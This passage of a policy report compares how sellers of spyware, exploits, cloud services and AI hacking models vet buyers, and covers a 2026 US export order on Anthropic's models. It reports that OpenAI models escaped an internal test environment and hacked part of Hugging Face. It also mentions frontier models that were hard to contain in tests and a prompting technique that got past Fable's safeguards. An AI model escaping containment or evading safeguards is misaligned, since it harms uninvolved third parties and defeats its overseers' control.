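The checks can go wrong. OpenAI removed some individuals from Blue after finding a technical error in its own verification process. It apologized but made them reapply, without promising to restore their access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a refused applicant described asking whether OpenAI had compared its records with those of the outside identity checker. The applicant said support staff kept repeating that they could not change the result. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the published rules.

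Neither company's terms include a refusal rate, which even NSO published until 2026. Google also has a program, the Fairwind Program, that gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its cybersecurity restrictions, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

### Biology researchers

Biologists have a similar problem, because a model that refuses dangerous questions about viruses may refuse a vaccine researcher too. Approval for cybersecurity work does not relax Anthropic's biology safeguards. But biomedical research organizations can also apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public version, Fable 5.2, has strong safeguards for both cybersecurity and biology.

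The case for a head start is probably weaker in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can immunize millions of people that quickly. Vetting in biology therefore has to keep the wrong people out for longer.

### The EU's wait for access

Most of the first organizations to use Mythos were American, including government agencies and several banks, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Britain's AI Security Institute could also test it, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could not.

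The European Commission and Anthropic held four or five meetings after the April announcement, but the talks stalled, The Next Web reported. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The next week OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company wanted to help protect Europe's institutions and utilities.

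Commission officials eventually flew to San Francisco to press their case. On June 1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Glasswing, though an ENISA spokesperson said the conditions were "still being agreed". The two sides were discussing how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online, which cited the Financial Times. Concern about this access was reasonable, because an agency that uses a hosted model to search its own networks may reveal their weaknesses to the company hosting it.

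Then the US government's June export order interrupted access to Anthropic's newest models. On July 1 the Commission confirmed that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September 10. ENISA still lacked the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

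ENISA therefore got the model about five months after JPMorganChase. The negotiations and the American order both contributed to the delay, though it is unclear how much each caused. The EU can write laws that bind Anthropic, but this power did not get its agency access any sooner. Meanwhile, the French bank BNP Paribas and the AI developer Mistral had begun work on a European alternative that would not depend on permission from an American company or government.

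### Who was left out

Glasswing began with organizations that were already rich and well defended. All eleven named partners are American, and most are large technology companies. Anthropic's announcement mentioned attacks on hospitals and schools, but no hospital or school was a named partner. In June the company acknowledged that power, water and healthcare had not been well represented in the first group.

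Anthropic mainly chose organizations whose software many others rely on. This favors large suppliers over the people who depend on them. An attack on a typical Glasswing partner might affect 100 million people, far more than would be affected if a country of ten million lost its whole power grid. Several of the first partners also sell security products, so early access could have given them an advantage over smaller competitors.

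Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such capabilities. About 200 organizations had access after the June expansion, at most one-thousandth of that number.

The reply is that a fix in widely used software protects everyone who installs it. A clinic in Malawi that runs Linux benefits from a Linux fix even if its staff have never heard of Glasswing. If Anthropic could safely admit only a few organizations at first, it made sense to choose those whose fixes would reach the most people.

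Good evidence supports at least part of this argument. Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by June. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Of the Linux flaws, 588 were new. Johnson reported that OpenAI had told the software's maintainers about all of them and that the flaws had been fixed.

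But finding a flaw does not fix it. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 had been fixed, and it acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. People then have to install the fixes, which may take months at a hospital with old equipment and one overworked technician. Until then, attackers may be able to turn a published fix into an exploit, as in Epoch AI's Firefox test. A fix to Linux also won't correct a weak password or a badly configured network. To find those problems, a hospital needs its own access to the models or someone to check its systems.

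Both companies have since tried to reach smaller defenders. Anthropic is putting Mythos into security products that hospitals and utilities already use, and in August it created a $35 million fund of free model use for securing open-source software. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for essential services in the United States and abroad, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. A school can now also apply for Defense Access if it has a paid plan and someone who knows how to use it.

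Poorer states are harder to reach. Their agencies can get access only if the developer serves their country, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak everywhere. A government with few security specialists may also have nobody to act on a long list of flaws. Such a government would benefit more from people who could make the repairs than from free access.

### Keeping the strongest models in-house

So far, both developers have withheld models only temporarily. Anthropic released Fable 5 within months of Mythos Preview. In August, OpenAI delayed Astra after the model reached "critical hacking abilities" in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By November, Astra was available with standard safeguards.

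Anthropic and OpenAI may not release their next models. Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

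A developer that did this would be the only customer for its own model. It would do the vetting, write the usage policy and investigate any breach, and nobody else would have a model as good until a competitor built one. This would keep the model from criminals and hostile governments unless they stole it. But the company would gain a tool for research and hacking that no other company or government had, and outsiders would have little way to know how the company was using it.

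Keeping a model internal might not protect outsiders either. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a major online repository for AI code. Hugging Face had not agreed to the tests that harmed it, and vetting customers could not have prevented the harm.

Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases. Either company could still use a withheld model to find flaws in other people's software and send fixes to the makers, much as Anthropic did with Mythos before giving anyone else access. Defenders would get fixes for the flaws the company chose to look for, but they could not use the model to search their own systems.

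## The US government's 2026 export order and trusted-partner list

Anthropic and OpenAI created their own programs to decide who could use their strongest hacking models. In June 2026 the US government took a much larger part in these decisions. It announced a voluntary program for reviewing new models, and ten days later used export law to cut foreigners off from two models Anthropic had just released.

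### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gives several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

A developer may ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, the organizations allowed to use it early. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public must then wait. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation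 and Security Executive Order* (2026).

All of this is voluntary on paper. The order says its section on these models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one anyway without statutory authority, and the order cited none.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, presents the order as a way to standardize what developers were already doing in programs such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's first list of partners included few such organizations.

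### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The order also set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury Department leads it, working with the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and other officials. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily.

Gold Eagle is meant to deal with the backlog that develops when models find flaws faster than people can fix them. If two AI developers and a bank all scan the same program, its maintainers may get three reports of one flaw and have to check each. The clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, confirms which flaws are real, decides which need fixing first and helps distribute the fixes, but it doesn't choose who may use a model.

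Software makers may be wary of the NSA's involvement, because US intelligence agencies also use undisclosed flaws to break into foreign systems. The order directs the clearinghouse to get flaws fixed, but doesn't specify whether an agency that learns of a flaw through the clearinghouse may exploit it before it is fixed.

### The letter of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to its Project Glasswing partners and Claude Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, to the public.

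On June 12, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic by letter from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The order was an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export license. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic instead covered nearly all non-Americans.

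The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer on a work visa, the law treats that as an export to Brazil. Lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose.

Although Americans could still lawfully use both models, Anthropic switched them off for everyone because the letter took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its ordinary filters check where customers are and who owns them, not each user's citizenship, and many people reach a model through their employer's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that customers might have to find every internal tool that automatically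 sent requests to the models.

### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

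The second ground fits the letter poorly because the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter also covered Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown, a law firm, called it unprecedented to use these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

It is also doubtful that using a model is an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the developer's computers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export unless technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought the department lacked this power.

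The Harvard essay considers the possible reply that giving a foreign company enough of Claude's answers may amount to giving it the technology, if the company can train its own model on them (a process called distillation). But the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from one. According to the essay, the mere possibility of distillation probably shouldn't count for more than the possibility of reconstructing source code. The reply is more persuasive when applied to a company that sends millions of questions than to an accountant in Toronto who wants help with a spreadsheet.

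Members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department on June 18 to ask which powers it was relying on and how it had reached its decision (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

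Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the order a week later, which gave the court less reason to rule on that claim.

### The security reason

The administration feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse the models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable and Mythos were the same model underneath, so anyone who bypassed all of Fable's safeguards would have had the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. An official who believed such a bypass existed would have had good reason to act that evening instead of starting a long review, because exploits can't be recalled. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the department's concern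 a factual basis.

The evidence that this happened is much weaker. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to take it seriously.

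Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then tested other models and that several less capable ones could find the same flaws. It also reports that every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those results are right, cutting foreigners off from Fable did not deprive them of the ability Amazon had reported.

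Anthropic had an obvious stake in this result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, also thought the government's reaction was far stronger than Amazon's findings justified. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). She had read the report because Anthropic shared it with her, so her view was not fully independent. Still, the public evidence makes a much stronger case for asking Anthropic to improve its filters than for a worldwide ban.

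Just Security noted speculation that the administration had singled out Anthropic, since the Pentagon had already labeled it a supply chain risk. But officials pressured OpenAI two weeks later, which makes retaliation less likely to be the whole explanation.

### How the models came back

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. The annex reportedly named more than 100 US institutions. These included major companies and government agencies, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Lutnick also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

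Mythos therefore returned before Fable, though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the government trusted easily identified users, such as a power company on the list, more than it trusted filters on a model anyone could use. However, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, when the export controls ended.

The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In return, Sobhan reports, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could restore the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

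Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but stopped more harmless coding requests. It promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. The executive order had made early access voluntary for developers. Anthropic says it had been working with the government on this approach for ten weeks, so it might have made some of these promises anyway. But it made them while the government was deciding whether to let it sell its best models.

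The two models had been offline for 18 days. Rasser (2026) argued for intermediate options in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and saw it as another reason for Europe to have its own AI.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had planned to launch its GPT-5.6 models to the public on June 26. Instead, it gave them only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Ordinary customers had to wait for models including GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model.

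OpenAI said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which may just mean that it told officials who they were. But Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as vetted by the federal government, and PYMNTS reported that the administration had approved them.

OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

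The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export order on Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly concluded that the voluntary program was really an involuntary approval system. OpenAI has not said that it feared an export order, but it had seen the government impose one on Anthropic, its closest competitor, two weeks earlier.

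### Who approves what

In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (July 18, 2026), Constantin reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that officials would approve the developers' partner lists.

The White House denies that it approves releases. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) had already described the government as essentially running a licensing system while officially denying it. The denial and the July report could both be accurate in a narrow sense, because approving a list of early users is different from approving a public launch. But OpenAI waited for the government's agreement before launching GPT-5.6 broadly, which put it in much the same position as a company legally required to wait.

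Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". He blamed a lack of preparation, saying the government had been dismissive of the risks and so had not hired the experts it needed.

### The unpublished framework

The framework required by the executive order was supposed to make the process more regular. The White House said it had met the August 1 deadline but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

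On August 4, officials briefed a group of technology companies on the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would get the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI developers objected. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Officials still planned a public event to promote the framework.

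The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A buyer refused early access can therefore still wait for a comparable open model, so the partner list matters most to organizations that can't wait.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign spy agency would like to know which utilities had been given a model. But neither reason explains why a company can't find out how to apply. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as possibly one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America, though nobody outside the administration seemed to understand how membership worked.

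More than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A large company that knows the rules can plan a launch around them, which gives it an advantage over smaller competitors that have to guess what the rules are.

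The framework was still unpublished on October 13. That day, in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies that want to test American models themselves, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. In December, Anthropic and US officials were still jointly reviewing applications for the company's highest tier of hacking access.

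### The six questions applied to the government

The executive order makes clear who is responsible for some decisions. The NSA director decides which models are covered, and Lutnick signed the letters to Anthropic. Unlike private companies' compliance staff, these officials answer to an elected president and have to explain themselves to Congress, as Kessler did. But Congress didn't write the rules for choosing partners, and voters can't judge those rules because they haven't seen them.

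The government has published less about its access rules than the companies it supervises have about theirs. Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants from applicants for each tier, and OpenAI describes its tiers. The government has published the executive order but not the framework or any criteria for trusted partners. Mayer Brown pointed out that the Commerce Department could have published a formal export control with technical thresholds, which would have shown every developer what concerned the department.

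The June order also treated similar products differently. It restricted Fable over an ability that, by Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shared. A common framework could correct this if officials applied the same tests to every developer, but outsiders can't check whether they do. Outsiders also can't check whether officials treat buyers equally. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who secretly gives early access to his own party's national committee but not the other party's. It gives no evidence that this has happened, but no public rule would prevent it.

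State control probably gave the government more information about AI models and their misuse. Officials can test a model before its release, and Anthropic has promised to tell them about malicious use. They can combine those reports with intelligence that no company has. But they still rely on the developer to notice misuse, and no developer monitors how open-weight models are used.

The government's penalty was far more powerful than any seller's. Anthropic can close a customer's account, but the Commerce Department made the company withdraw two products from every customer in one evening. The penalty was also poorly targeted, since it cut off American defenders who had done nothing wrong, even though the letter allowed them to keep using the models.

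Government involvement improved the options for appeal only slightly. Anthropic called for a "transparent, fair, clear" legal process when the government blocked its models, though its own terms offer refused applicants no appeal. The executive order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, and no public procedure lets a rejected organization contest its exclusion from the partner list. Legion LegalTech could sue over the export order because it was a formal decision, but OpenAI's customers had no order to challenge when the company agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

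## How the sellers' methods compare, and whether they prevent misuse

The eight cases differ widely in how much the seller publishes and in what it can see after a sale. Hardly any seller offers a refused buyer an independent hearing.

| Case | Who writes the rule? | Published? | Like buyers treated alike? | Can the seller see the use? | Penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSO Group | NSO executives, within Israel's export licenses | Scoring method, but not the excluded countries | Partly: fixed scores, plus "strategic input" from governments | Only if the customer opens its log | Retraining, suspension or remote shutdown | Victims can complain but may never learn the result |
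| Paragon | Paragon | General statements only | Unknown | Only if the customer opens its log | End of the contract | None known |
| Exploit brokers | Each broker, mostly along alliance lines | Rarely | By alliance, whatever the buyer's conduct | No | No further sales | None known |
| Cloud providers | Microsoft; for Nimbus, largely Israel | Microsoft's terms, but not the adjusted Nimbus terms | No: Israel got special terms for Nimbus | Amount of storage, but not content | Loss of some services; Nimbus reportedly forbids this | Microsoft let the ministry respond |
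| AI: country and owner | Each developer | Yes, mostly without reasons | Mostly, though control of a firm is hard to judge | Requests, but not who is behind a reseller | Suspension or closure of the account | Arbitration for Anthropic's customers, not for refused firms |
| AI: Anthropic and the Pentagon | Anthropic, until the Pentagon rejected its limits | The two disputed limits | No: looser terms for the military | Not on classified networks, according to Anthropic | Withholding new versions | Negotiation |
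| AI: vetted hacking models | Each developer, with the US government for Anthropic's top tier | Criteria, but not refusal rates | Outsiders can't check | Mostly, with some exemptions from data retention | Loss of access | None, though some applicants may try again |
| US export order and partner list | Commerce Department, NSA director and developers | Executive order, but not the framework | Outsiders can't check | Mainly through developers' reports | Ban on nearly all foreign users | Courts for a formal order; none known for the list |

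AI developers publish the most detailed criteria. They get applications from many people they know nothing about, so they need standard rules, whereas a company with a few dozen government customers can negotiate with each one in private.

### What each criterion can catch

Research on weapons gives some support to choosing buyers by type of government. *Still Tools of Repression?* (Pfaff and Brender, 2018) compared small-arms imports with abuses such as torture and political killing in 176 countries from 1991 to 2010. In autocracies, higher imports were associated with more repression, while the results for democracies were mixed. *Tools of the torturer?*, which covers 1992 to 2004, also found a much higher risk in autocracies. The direct link between imports and abuse was small, but the overall effect of small arms could be large, because civil wars require many of them and lead to severe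 abuses.

These correlations don't prove that refusing a sale would have protected anyone, because governments that are already repressive may buy more guns. Spyware is also easier to misuse in secret than a gun, so a democracy's courts and voters are less likely to notice the misuse. A rule based on the type of government can exclude the worst police states, but it still allows sales to an agency in a democracy that spies on journalists.

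Choosing buyers by alliance mainly protects the seller's own country, and a rule about who owns the buyer guards against governments that could force it to hand over what it has bought. Neither method protects people whom an allied government targets at home, or stops a fraudster with a company in a permitted country.

Checks on professional role, such as requiring proof of past security testing, keep out most criminals who have no such record. They would probably not have caught Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager who sold the company's exploits to a Russian broker, because his credentials would have been excellent.

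Intended use is the only one of these criteria that directly concerns misuse, but it is the hardest to verify before a sale. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that developers could ask for a written statement of intended use and review it, much as universities review risky research. A dishonest applicant can write a convincing statement, so the statement is more useful after the sale, when the seller can compare it with what the buyer does. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better AI than attackers, adds that access could end once the buyer has finished a specific job, such as fixing the zero-days in one piece of software. Even a buyer who lied would have the tool for only a short time.

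### What sellers can see and what buyers want to hide

An exploit broker has no control after the sale. NSO and Microsoft can cut a customer off, but NSO needs permission to read the customer's log, and Microsoft won't open the customer's files. The developer of a hosted AI model can exert the most control because every request passes through its computers and it can log them all.

Sellers can't always detect misuse from logs. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of a virus's surface are recognized by human antibodies. The user might be a vaccine researcher, or someone who has broken a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. Wybitul proposes that models refuse such questions by default and answer users who have proved who they are or hold a biosafety certificate. An identity check would cost less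 than $2 per user. He estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests.

Nobody has tested the proposal. It would also reduce privacy, because the developer would hold a record linking named people to sensitive questions, and a government could demand that record or a hacker could steal it. Researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificate might also lose access.

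Automated monitoring could reduce the intrusion. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes a system that keeps and inspects a cloud customer's logs only when a precise detector finds signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. But according to the paper, monitoring on the necessary scale may not be legal or commercially viable, and critics consider identity checks on cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules.

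A buyer's privacy depends heavily on its bargaining power. An individual who wants Anthropic's lowest tier of hacking access shows a government ID and normally lets the company keep records of each session. Intelligence agencies keep Pegasus and Graphite logs on their own premises, Israel negotiated secrecy for Nimbus, and the Pentagon ran Claude on networks that Anthropic says it could not see into. States have better reasons for secrecy than most customers, but they can also do more harm, so sellers often have the least information about the customers whose misuse would be most serious.

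### How substitution changes the result

Suppose 100 applicants want to buy a hacking tool and 10 of them would misuse it. The seller rejects 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. Only 2 of its 83 customers will misuse the tool, so the seller can reasonably say that its vetting works.

But if 6 of the 8 rejected misusers buy a similar tool elsewhere, 8 of the original 10 still have the capability. Misuse has fallen by 20%, not 80%. The general rule is:

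reduction in misuse = share of misusers rejected × share of those who find no substitute

If a seller rejects 8 of 10 misusers and 6 of those 8 find a substitute, vetting reduces misuse by 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. If half of the rejected misusers found a substitute, the reduction would be 40%, and if all of them did, it would be zero. With substitution at the original rate, rejecting all 10 misusers would raise the reduction only to 25%, whereas still rejecting 8 but cutting the number who find a substitute from 6 to 3 would raise it to 50%.

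The calculation assumes that every misuser does the same harm and that an equally good substitute is available immediately. If finding a substitute takes time, refusal is more effective for a while. For example, if the 6 misusers need six months to find one, misuse falls by 50% in the first year and by 20% after that. Refusing access to a closed AI model has a similar temporary effect when open-weight models are some months behind.

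No study has measured how often buyers find substitutes for any of the products in the eight cases, but there is good evidence that some do. Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, found that governments which had bought from the older spyware companies FinFisher and Hacking Team moved on to NSO, Cytrox and Candiru. Some buyers already have several suppliers. Researchers found NSO's Pegasus and Cytrox's Predator on the phone of the Egyptian opposition politician Ayman Nour at the same time. A Pakistan-based hacking group downloaded a free spy tool from the code-sharing site GitHub and modified it slightly.

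Free substitutes are common in biology too, and one developer's vetting can do little about a capability that several others give away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that judged 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools to have high potential for misuse. Of these, 61.5% were fully open source. In another survey, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

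A refused buyer may also change its methods. *Embargoes, weapons, and violence* (Jadoon and Early, 2024) studied arms embargoes from 1989 to 2004. It found support for the theory that a government weakened by an embargo may turn to repressing civilians, and that access to other suppliers makes this less likely. It isn't clear that the same applies to spyware, but a police force that can't hack a journalist's phone might arrest her instead. So even if refused buyers have no other supplier, rejecting 80% of misusers might not prevent 80% of the harm.

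### Evidence from spyware buyers and export licenses

The best cross-country data show which governments bought surveillance tools, but not whether sellers' vetting worked. Feldstein and Kot's inventory covers spyware and the equipment police use to extract data from seized phones. At least 74 governments (44 autocracies and 30 democracies) bought one or both from commercial firms between 2011 and 2023. The inventory relies heavily on public reporting, so it probably overrepresents the few companies that journalists have investigated most.

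Freedom House, an American democracy organization, found that at least 19 of 48 governments that pursue critics abroad use commercial spyware, so sellers as a group have evidently not kept it from such governments. But the figure doesn't show how many more would have it if no seller had ever refused a buyer. To find out, researchers would need to compare the buyers that sellers accepted with similar ones they refused, but NSO and Paragon keep the names of both secret.

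Export licensing should be easier to study because governments keep records of each decision. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, including 233 for systems that intercept telecommunications. It gives approvals and denials only as EU-wide totals. Under the Commission's guidelines, member states report destinations separately from types of technology, so readers usually can't tell which technology went to which country.

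Human Rights Watch tried to get around this for *Looking the Other Way* (2026) by sending records requests to all 27 EU member states. Only seven supplied the data. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, did not.

Two of the seven replies showed sales that a careful authority might have stopped. Bulgaria licensed intrusion software, interception systems or both for sale to Azerbaijan in 2022, after security researchers had documented Azerbaijani authorities using such tools against journalists and activists. Poland licensed interception systems for sale to Rwanda in 2023. Its ministry told Human Rights Watch that several agencies had assessed the risk to human rights and found none.

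These cases are good evidence that licensing lets equipment reach governments with a record of abuse. But Human Rights Watch did not trace the exported systems to particular victims, and nobody knows how many sales licensing deterred. No study has established whether licensing reduces abuse overall. Companies may also be able to choose among licensing authorities. *Whose Politics?* (Wagner, 2021) describes some jurisdictions as "export control havens" that avoid such controls altogether.

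### Evidence on checking AI users

Proposals for vetting AI users often borrow from banks, which must identify their customers and look for signs of money laundering. Google DeepMind's paper recommends this model, but banks' record is discouraging. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) ran a global field experiment and found that banks barely responded to a customer's risk or potential reward. They suggest that banks may be following routines. The criminologist Peter Reuter told Maryland Today that the results of global money-laundering controls were "somewhere between disappointing and wretched".

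The law requires banks to vet their customers, and it mostly doesn't require AI developers to. But a developer with a few hundred vetted customers can examine each one far more closely than a bank with millions can.

Companies that export AI chips have a similar weakness. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), they check that a buyer isn't a front mostly by collecting information such as its address, incorporation date and financial statements. A well-prepared front company can supply all of these. The paper recommends more thorough checks for high-risk sales. In biology, *BioTIER* (2026) found that related fields already verify users through their institutions, but AI developers had not systematically adopted the practice. Anthropic has since begun offering its Mythos models to biomedical research organizations that apply.

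The strongest study of managed access measures how it helped the organizations given access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk 2026) uses public records of software flaws to compare firms that had Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's rules excluded. After Glasswing began, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the excluded firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

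The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. But the share fell because more flaws were disclosed, while the number exploited did not change. Mosk's results are consistent with defenders finding flaws before attackers did, but they don't show that attacks became less common.

The study has other limits. Anthropic chose the firms, which were already among the world's largest software makers, and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the fixes. Part of the benefit probably depended on the lack of a good substitute at the time. In a US government test of exploit writing, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

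Excluding honest people unexpectedly changed where they looked for software flaws. Independent researchers, who earn a reward for each valid flaw they report to a company, had no access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there but about two and a half times as many in other companies' products, so some of the firms without Mythos got more help from people.

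No study compares how often vetted and unvetted users misuse AI models. Developers have much of the data needed for this comparison in their records of applications, refusals and suspended accounts. Outsiders could also test the vetting with fake applications, as researchers have done with firms that set up companies for clients. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) draw on more than 12,000 requests for illegal, untraceable shell companies, which researchers sent in two rounds about nine years apart. The second round let them look for changes after governments tightened their rules.

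### What sellers gain or lose by refusing

Refusing a sale costs the seller money immediately, while the harm from a bad sale falls mostly on people who are not its customers. NSO Group's *NSO Transparency Report* puts the sales opportunities it had rejected on human rights grounds at more than $300 million. That overstates the lost revenue, since some of those deals would have fallen through anyway or failed to get an export license. Still, when a less careful competitor makes the sale instead, the company that refused loses the revenue and may not protect anyone.

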